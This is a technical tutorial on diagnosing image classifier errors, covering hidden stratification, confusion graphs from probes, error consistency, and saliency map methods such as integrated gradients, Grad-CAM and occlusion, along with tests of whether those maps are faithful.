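A class usually contains several subtypes, and a good score for the class may hide a bad score for one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Their clearest example is a network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured the network's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

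The network scored 0.87 overall. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. He then marked whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain. The network scored 0.94 on cases with a drain but only 0.77 on cases without one. Patients with a drain are already being treated, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall score hid this because 80% of the test cases had a drain.

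The second step let the radiologist measure how often drains appeared among the cases that the network got right, which he could not have learned from the errors alone.

Searching through errors works only if someone spots the pattern, and the two main alternatives have weaknesses too. Researchers can compare scores across recorded attributes such as age, sex or scanner, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the attributes that developers have. They can also use an algorithm to cluster the embeddings of one class, then compare the clusters' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, chest drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same procedure barely separated images with metal implants from the rest. *Revealing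 Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one possible reason. Training encourages a network to ignore variations that don't help it predict the label, so its embeddings may not contain the difference that defines the subgroup.

### Misleading features

The network seems to have recognised the disease from the drains used to treat it. Comparing subgroups cannot prove this, because cases with and without drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Proving it requires an intervention, such as removing the drain from the image and running the network again.

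Fröhlich and colleagues tested whether leaf colour contributed to their network's confusion of maples and oaks. The network often mistook maples for oaks, and less often oaks for maples. In CIFAR-100, many maples have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks are green. The researchers recoloured ten images by hand, five from each class. When they made three autumn maples green, the network's prediction changed from maple to oak for two and to willow for the third. They also gave two green maples autumn colours. The network had classified one of these as an oak but now classified it as a maple. It had already classified the other as a maple, and the probability it gave that class rose by about one percentage point. Recolouring the five oaks made the network rate all of them as more maple-like, but changed the predicted class of only two.

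Every change went in the predicted direction, so leaf colour affects this network's output. Other features matter too, since the network still classified three of the five recoloured oaks as oaks. Ten images are too few to show how much of the confusion between the two classes comes from colour. Recolouring the sky by a similar amount would be a useful control, because any conspicuous edit might change the prediction.

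### Confusion matrices for hidden layers

These cases came out of GRAPHIC, a method that Fröhlich and colleagues developed to trace confusions through a network's layers. A hidden layer does not predict classes, so they train a linear probe on its activations and make a confusion matrix from the probe's predictions. The labels used to train the probe determine what the matrix means:

- With true labels, the probe's accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at that layer.
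- With the network's own predictions as labels, the probe learns to imitate the network, including its errors. The matrix then shows how much of the network's behaviour a linear classifier can already read at that layer.

Repeating this at intervals during training gives one matrix per layer and epoch (a full pass through the training data). The team trained ResNet-50 for 71 epochs on CIFAR-100, fitting new probes to each of its four blocks every five epochs. They also trained EffVit, a small vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them), for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 341 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained the probes on 80% of the training images and computed the matrices on the other 20% and on the validation set. The validation images are the better guide because the network had also trained on the 20% held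 out from the probes, and by the end EffVit made almost no errors on them.

To turn a matrix into a graph, GRAPHIC normalises the rows and sets the diagonal to zero. Each class becomes a node, and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ has a weight $A_{ij}$, the share of class $i$ that the probe assigned to $j$. An algorithm then divides the classes into communities that are mostly confused among themselves. It looks for the division with the highest modularity:

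$$Q = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same community}} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{a_i b_j}{t} \right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the total weight of the arrows leaving class $i$, $b_j$ is the total weight of the arrows arriving at class $j$, and $t$ is the total weight in the graph. The term $a_i b_j / t$ is the expected confusion if errors depended only on how error-prone class $i$ is and how often class $j$ is wrongly predicted, regardless of community. A modularity above 0.3 conventionally counts as evidence of real groups.

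After one epoch, when ResNet-50 was right about 3% of the time, most of its wrong predictions were for a few classes, including computer keyboard, sea and possum. When the team changed the order of the training images but kept the same initial weights, keyboard remained a common wrong prediction, but road and bear replaced sea and possum. Confusions this early partly reflect which images the network was trained on most recently, and provide little information about the classes. By the end, with accuracy at 70%, the communities made sense to a person, with groups such as people, trees and animals. Errors also stayed largely within the two broad groups of natural and man-made things, which was not true of random groups of the same sizes.

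The method showed that the network misclassified flatfish as men, but not the reverse. The flatfish class contains many photographs of anglers holding up their catch. In the second of ResNet-50's four blocks, flatfish belonged to the community of human classes, but by the last block the link was weak. Fröhlich and colleagues note that an earlier graph method, which drops weak confusions and ignores their direction, did not detect it.

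This case could have two causes. The man is in the picture, so "man" is arguably a second correct label, but he is also a misleading feature if the network uses him to recognise the fish. Cropping him out and running the network again would help to show whether it does. The graph can't settle this, because probes do not show what the network uses. On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, the graphs pointed to overlapping classes. Many of the "sports cars" were convertibles, and many "Egyptian cats" had tabby markings.

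Probes trained on true labels also showed a difference between the two designs. In every block of ResNet-50, the classes became easier to separate as training went on and then levelled off. In EffVit, separability rose and then fell in the early layers, but kept rising in the later ones. The same thing happened in versions with 12, 8 and 4 layers and on Tiny ImageNet. The team suggests that this may be due to how early transformer layers mix local and global information, but they did not test this. A confusion matrix from an early transformer layer can therefore get worse while the network improves, and the errors it shows are not necessarily errors of the network.

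Retraining the probes with different random seeds changed GRAPHIC's communities little, but this does not test how much the communities would change if the network itself were retrained.

### Whether two classifiers make the same mistakes

Two networks can have identical confusion matrices and still fail on different images. Each might mistake 20 of 100 maples for oaks, with no maple misclassified by both. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which measures the extent to which two classifiers are right and wrong on the same images. It can compare two networks, or a network and a person.

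Suppose that network 1 is right on 90 of 100 images and network 2 on 80, and that they share 8 errors. Both are then right on 78 images and both wrong on 8, so their observed agreement is $p_o = 0.86$. Much of that is unavoidable, because both networks are usually right. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be

$$p_e = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that would be possible:

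$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.46$$

A kappa of zero means that the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means that they overlap less. In this example, kappa would be only 0.62 even if network 2 repeated all ten of network 1's errors, because network 2 makes ten more. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy always limits kappa in this way, and that kappa is undefined when both classifiers are perfect. A low value may therefore reflect unequal accuracy more than different mistakes. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image networks on unusual pictures, kappa between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

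Kappa compares two networks only by whether each answer was right, so they count as agreeing if one calls a maple an oak and the other calls it a willow. To study the cell for maples taken for oaks, a researcher should calculate kappa on the maple images alone, comparing whether each network answered "oak" instead of whether it was wrong. This leaves few images, so the result needs a bootstrap interval.

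Error consistency helps narrow down the cause. If separately trained networks misclassify different maple images, chance in training probably plays a large part. If they misclassify the same images and people do too, wrong labels or overlapping classes are likely. If the networks misclassify the same images but people get them right, the most likely cause is a failing subgroup or a misleading feature.

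*Beyond accuracy* interprets a positive kappa as a sign of similar strategies, but wrong labels can make kappa positive even when the strategies aren't similar. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and two networks are both marked down on all of those images. If each network gets 90% of the correctly labelled images right, with independent errors, each has a measured accuracy of 81% and kappa is about 0.47, even though the networks share no more real errors than chance would produce. Relabelling should therefore come before any comparison of errors.

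## Computing a saliency map

If several networks mistake the same maple for an oak and people do not, it makes sense to look for the part of the photograph that led to the mistake. A saliency map can suggest one by marking important pixels, but "important" has several meanings. A pixel may be important because changing it slightly would change the oak score, because removing it would lower the score, or because it accounts for some of the difference between this photograph's score and that of a blank image. Each meaning has its own formula, and the maps can differ a great deal. Even a correctly computed map needs testing before anyone treats it as faithful to the network.

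### From one score to a coloured picture

A gradient map uses the first meaning. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by comparison with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates its logit for class $c$:

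$$s_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The map displays the weights $w$ of this approximation, so it describes the network's behaviour only for images very close to $x_0$.

To make one, the researcher first picks an output. This is usually the score of the predicted class, but for an error it is worth making a second map for the true class. The score can be the logit $s_c$ or the probability $p_c$, whose gradient is

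$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives this formula for hidden activations, and it also holds for pixels. Because of the sum, a pixel can get a high score by lowering the logits of other classes, even if it doesn't affect the logit of class $c$. The gradient also shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, it equals $p_1 p_2$ times the gradient of $s_1 - s_2$, and $p_1 p_2$ falls from 0.25 when the classes are tied to about 0.01 when one has a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the log probability shrinks too. *GAUGE* (2026) uses the logit to avoid this.

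Fading alone does not change the picture, because it shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same factor and the colour scale then stretches them again. In an exercise, Birchfield asks readers to compare the two maps for a network that separates cats from automobiles with a single score. The maps should look identical for that network, apart from rounding errors. With more classes, the sum also includes the gradients of the other classes, which can change the pattern.

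Logits have a different weakness. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. If brightening one pixel raises every logit at a rate of 2, the pixel's logit gradient is 2 even though the pixel has no effect on the prediction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two networks with the same probabilities can therefore have very different logit maps, and *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that a single logit's gradient may be uninformative about the classifier. Both papers prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. In practice, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods performed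 quite differently on logits and on probabilities.

To examine a confusion between two classes, it is often best to compute the gradient of the difference between their logits, such as $s_\text{oak} - s_\text{maple}$. Anything added equally to both logits cancels out, the gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, and the sign of the difference shows which of the two classes has the higher logit.

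The backward pass then returns one gradient for each colour value in the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, three per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of each pixel's three gradients. The alternative is to add the three together. If a pixel's gradients for red, green and blue are 0.6, −0.5 and 0, the maximum is 0.6 and the sum is 0.1. The maximum shows whether any change of colour would matter, whereas the sum shows whether brightening all three colours equally would.

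The researcher has to decide whether to keep the sign of the sum. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues suggest in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the choice depends on the data. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient marks a place where a brighter pixel would raise the class score. In ordinary photographs, a white ball on a dark background might have positive gradients and a dark ball on a white background negative ones, although the ball matters equally in both. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, but absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

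The last step is to scale the gradients to a colour range, which can make the map unreadable or misleading. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour represents the largest gradient, almost the whole map turns black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. Stretching each map to fill the colour range also hides how strong the gradients were. A map from an untrained network can then look as vivid as one from a trained network, so maps meant for comparison need a shared scale.

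Signed maps need a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero. Some software multiplies the map by the photograph, which makes the result look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the map has none. Showing the map beside the photograph is safer.

### SmoothGrad

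Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the speckles may be accurate, but they propose that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They gradually added noise to an image, always too little for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at one pixel rose and fell considerably, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

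If so, an average over nearby images should be more informative than the gradient at one exact point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$. The noise level $\sigma$ affects the resulting map most. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting it to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies.

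The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the signed average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network's score. The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any such function.

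Adding noise gives some copies impossible pixel values. When a pixel is already at maximum brightness, half of the noise pushes it out of the range the network was trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to these values, and in a simple experiment put their share at up to about 12.6%.

The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, meaning that the highlights fell on the object. That makes the maps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the network's computation.

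Changing how a network is trained can also make its maps cleaner. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it fail. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of the gradient maps, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total saliency, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. The cleaner maps come from a different network, so they cannot explain the original network's mistakes.

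### When the score has levelled off

A gradient can also be zero for a feature on which the whole prediction rests. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $1 - (1 - x) = x$ when $x$ is below 1, and equals 1 when $x$ is above 1, because ReLU then returns zero. Its slope is 1 until $x = 1$ and zero after that.

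When the input rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since there is only one input, it must be responsible for the whole increase. But the function is already flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and a gradient map would show nothing. This problem is called saturation.

One common variation on the gradient map multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

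For a linear score $w^\top x + b$, multiplying the gradient by the input gives $w_i x_i$, exactly the amount that input $i$ adds to the score. The map then shows contribution instead of sensitivity, with almost no extra computation. This does not help with saturation, since an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still gets $2 \times 0 = 0$.

SmoothGrad hardly helps either. If $\sigma$ is 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

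### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the problem by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. In their method, integrated gradients, the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the image. If the baseline is black, the image fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in that pixel.

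In the one-input example, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 in the first half, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 in the second half:

$$\text{IG} = (2 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\, d\alpha\right) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

That is exactly how much the output rose. The match is an example of completeness, the property that the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. To prove it, write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the gradient at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 then gives

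$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i.$$

A pixel's three colour-channel scores should be added here, rather than reduced to the largest absolute value, because completeness makes their sum the pixel's share of the total.

Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the example, their formula gives 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300, assuming the usual convention that ReLU has a slope of zero at the corner. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the researcher should use more points.

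Passing the check shows that the total is right, but not that the method divided it sensibly among the pixels. A curved path from the same baseline would give the same total but a different map. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path guaranteed to give equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and whose values match in the image and also match in the baseline.

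Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, also avoid saturation but need only one backward pass. They replace gradients with rules for dividing each layer's output among its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize these rules because the resulting scores depend on how the network is built, and they give an example of two networks that produce the same output for every input but get different scores from both methods.

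### Choosing a baseline

With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i = x_i' = 0$, so the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero and the pixel's score is zero, however large its gradient is along the path. Integrated gradients will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball correctly. Smilkov and colleagues make the same point about multiplying a gradient by the image, which implicitly uses zero as the baseline.

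A network with two inputs shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that it measures contrast by subtracting the brightness of a pixel on the ball from the brightness of a pixel in the background. The ball pixel is black (0) and the background pixel is white (1), so the output is 1. A uniform baseline of any shade gives an output of 0. The gradient is −1 for the ball and 1 for the background everywhere, so the integrals are trivial:

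| Baseline | Score of ball pixel | Score of background pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three maps satisfy completeness and none contains an error. Each shows how the output changes as the input moves from a different starting image (black, grey or white) to the actual image.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores close to zero for the class and contains no signal of its own. The second condition rules out, for example, a photograph of a microscope that someone has subtly altered to score zero for "elephant", because the map would partly reflect the alterations. They recommend a black image but note that random noise also meets both conditions. Requiring a near-zero score makes sense for probabilities, but a logit of zero has no special meaning, so a map of a logit is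 always a comparison with the baseline.

Other common baselines are the average training image, a blurred copy of the photograph, and a random selection of training images. The last option, called expected gradients, averages the maps from many baselines, so no single colour is automatically ignored, but it needs many more backward passes. The choice of baseline also affects the maps of real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which black and average baselines could give opposite signs to most features of the same image.

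A researcher who uses a library's "zero baseline" should also check what colour zero represents. Many programs subtract the average colour from every image before it enters the network, as Simonyan and colleagues did. A zero image is then uniformly the average colour instead of black, so pixels of that colour disappear from the map.

### A recipe that subtracts the wrong thing

The small public repository that packages all three plots for handwritten digits uses a baseline in another way. Its documentation tells users to compute the gradient at the image, subtract the gradient at an empty image, and multiply the result by the image:

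$$r_i = x_i\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The stated reason is that only the network's focus above its baseline level should count. This sounds sensible, like subtracting background noise from a recording, and the recipe contains the same ingredients as integrated gradients. But in the one-input example the gradient is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so

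$$r = 2 \times (0 - 1) = -2.$$

The input raised the output by 1, but the recipe gives a decrease of 2. The recipe also fails for a linear function $w^\top x + b$. The gradient with respect to input $i$ is $w_i$ at every point, so the two gradients cancel and $r_i = x_i(w_i - w_i) = 0$ for every input, no matter how strongly the output depends on it. The resulting map is blank, even though linear functions are the one case in which everyone agrees on the answer, which is $w_i x_i$ for a zero baseline.

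Both failures occur because the recipe responds to curvature, since the difference between two gradients measures how much the slope changes between the baseline and the image. A straight line has no curvature, and a rising curve that flattens out has negative curvature. For $f(x) = x^2$, the recipe gives $2x^2$, which has the correct sign but is twice the actual rise. Integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input and averages the gradients, so its scores add up to the change in the output.

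Looking at the maps would probably not reveal the mistake. MNIST digits are white on black, so multiplying by the image sets the whole background to zero and leaves the shape of the digit. A grid of random numbers multiplied by the image would have that shape too. A new method should therefore be tested first on functions whose correct answers are known, such as a linear function and a saturated one, which take only a few minutes to try.

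### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) scores regions instead of pixels. In a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image the network detected one pattern. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions in feature map $A^k$ to get one weight for that map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

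$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions. Here is an invented example with two feature maps of four positions each, and the gradients of the logit with respect to them:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

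The average gradients are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$, so the first pattern counts for the class and the second against it. The weighted sum is

$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ } \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, and the top left corner is highlighted. In the bottom left corner, evidence for and against the class cancels out. The top right corner has the strongest evidence, but it is against the class, so ReLU removes it. Bau gives the rule without ReLU, which would keep the −3 visible and can be more useful for examining an error.

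Averaging the gradients discards information. If the gradients for the first map were 0 in the left column and 1 in the right, their average would still be 0.5 and the picture would stay the same. Yet the first pattern appears only on the left, where slightly changing either activation would not affect the logit. A variant named HiResCAM avoids this problem by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. In many modern networks, the problem does not arise at the last convolutional layer because the network averages each feature map before a final linear layer, which makes all the gradients within a map equal.

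The choice of layer changes a Grad-CAM image most. In a standard ResNet-50, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Enlarging this grid to the size of the input image produces smooth blobs, whose outlines carry no information about details smaller than that square. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its patterns, such as edges and textures, are less specific to a class.

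### Covering parts of the image

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* describes occlusion as a sensitivity analysis of the classifier's output. If $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with patch $P$ covered by a grey square, the patch's score is

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P}).$$

Covering a patch changes the input a lot, so saturation is less of a problem than with gradients. In the one-input example, replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, as it should. A large change in the logits can still produce only a small change in probability. If covering a patch reduces one class's lead over the other from 10 to 6 logits, that class's probability drops only from 0.99995 to 0.9975.

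The size of the patch has the greatest influence on the map. A small patch may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one cannot show which part mattered. The fill colour acts as a baseline, so a grey square on a grey road changes little. The square also adds edges that were not in the photograph, which can cause errors.

Occlusion fails when either of two parts of the image is enough to produce the output. Suppose a face detector outputs 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 if neither is. Covering one eye at a time leaves the output at 1, so both eyes get a score of zero.

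RISE covers many places at once, chosen at random. It runs the network on $N$ masked copies of the image and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x^{(n)})\, z_i^{(n)},$$

where $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$th masked copy, $z_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ is visible in it and 0 if not, and $p$ is the chance that a pixel is visible. With enough masks, the score is the average output over the copies in which the pixel is visible.

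The output is always 1 when the left eye is visible, so the left eye scores 1, and so does the right eye. A background pixel has no influence on the output. If each eye is visible half the time, independently of the other, that pixel's score is the chance that at least one eye is visible, which is 0.75. RISE therefore finds both eyes, but the researcher has to subtract the average output before reading the map, or a colour scale that starts at zero will make the background look important.

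RISE scores also contain sampling noise. If the output varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each pixel is visible half the time, a pixel's score has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 masks and 0.009 with 1,000. Differences between pixels smaller than the standard error are probably due to chance. A second run with new masks shows which parts of the map are stable.

### LIME and SHAP

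LIME also runs the network on randomly masked copies of the image, usually hiding whole regions of similar colour. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each region's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The scores therefore describe the linear model, which may fit the network badly, and they depend heavily on how the software divides the image and which copies count as similar. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME can miss a saturated feature if none of the masked copies fall outside the flat part of the function.

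SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's earnings among its members. It adds the regions to a baseline one by one, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. With 20 regions there are about a million combinations to test, so in practice SHAP estimates the average from a sample. Its scores add up to the same total as those of integrated gradients, but the individual scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase of 1 to the first input, because the first input is always the smaller along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because neither can raise the output without the other. The researchers call the choice between the two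 answers "somewhat subjective". SHAP's result, like occlusion's, depends on what replaces a missing region.

### Attention maps

A vision transformer can also produce an attention map, which looks like a saliency map. Each layer updates the vector for every image patch using a weighted average of information from all patches. The weights, known as attention, are positive and add up to one. Many of these networks also have an extra vector, the class token, from which the last layer computes the logits. Colouring each patch by the class token's attention to it gives the attention map, which requires no computation beyond the ordinary forward pass.

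The attention weights from one layer can be misleading, because earlier layers mix information from other patches into each patch's vector. Suppose a network has two layers. In the first, patch A attends only to patch B, and in the second, the class token attends only to A. The second layer's map puts all the weight on A, although some of the information the class token receives came from B.

Attention rollout follows the information through all the layers by multiplying their attention matrices:

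$$R = \frac{A^{(L)} + I}{2} \cdots \frac{A^{(2)} + I}{2} \cdot \frac{A^{(1)} + I}{2}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the connection that carries each vector past the layer unchanged, and rollout assumes that this connection contributes half of the layer's output. In the example, half of the class token's weight stays on that token. The other half goes to A's position, and rollout splits it equally between A and B, so each patch gets 0.25.

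Rollout better shows where information could have come from, but neither picture measures the effect on the output. The formula contains no class, so the map for "maple" is the same as the map for "oak". It also ignores what the vectors contain and what later layers do with them, so a patch can have a high weight and still leave every logit unchanged. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which quite different attention weights produced nearly identical predictions. They also describe a method that passes the class score back through both the attention and the other parts of each layer. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion also work on transformers, and each at least starts from the output that needs explaining.

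### Cost, choices and disagreement

A forward pass runs the network once, and a backward pass computes one set of gradients. For a single map, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | A high score means that | Cost | Most influential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slightly changing the pixel would move the output | 1 backward pass | Logit or probability, sign |
| Input times gradient | the pixel adds much to a linear approximation | 1 backward pass | What the value zero stands for |
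| SmoothGrad | the output is sensitive to the pixel in many similar images | About 50 backward passes | Noise level |
| Integrated gradients | the pixel accounts for much of the rise from the baseline | 20 to 300 backward passes | Baseline |
| Grad-CAM | the region contains patterns that favour the class | 1 backward pass | Layer |
| Occlusion | covering the patch lowers the output | Hundreds of forward passes | Patch size |
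| RISE | the output is high when the pixel is visible | 1 forward pass per mask | Size and fill of the masks |
| LIME | the region has a large weight in a linear imitation | 1 forward pass per masked copy | Regions and similarity |
| SHAP | the region adds much on average over all orders | 1 forward pass per sampled combination | What replaces a missing region |
| Attention rollout | information could have flowed from the patch | 1 forward pass | How to combine heads and layers |

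(The heads in the last row are the several sets of attention weights that each layer computes in parallel.)

Saliency maps often differ because methods define importance in different ways. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They argue that a difference between two maps is informative about the network only if both were made with the same choices, such as the same output and baseline. The contrast example supports this, since the black and white baselines produced opposite results for a network whose workings are completely known. When two maps conflict, the researcher should first recompute them with matching outputs and baselines. If they still differ, the researcher should cover the region where they differ and check whether the score changes.

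## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Covering a disputed region tests only one part of one map. A saliency map is meant to rank every pixel or patch in an image by its importance to a particular network's output. Randomisation tests check whether the map depends on the network by scrambling the network's weights and computing the map again. Deletion and insertion tests check the ranking by removing or restoring the highest-ranked parts of the image and recording how the output changes. A map can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and small choices in a test's design can determine the result.

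### Scrambling the network

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, without using a network or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A person could easily mistake the outline of a bird for the reason a network answered "bird". The paper proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

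The weight test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

For the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a second network of the same design until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, but it did no better than guessing on test images. They compared the two networks' maps of the same test images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

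Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation did worse. It produces cleaner pictures by setting negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps for an ImageNet network hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and on handwritten digits it still marked most of the digit for a network trained on shuffled labels.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. But the correlation between their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

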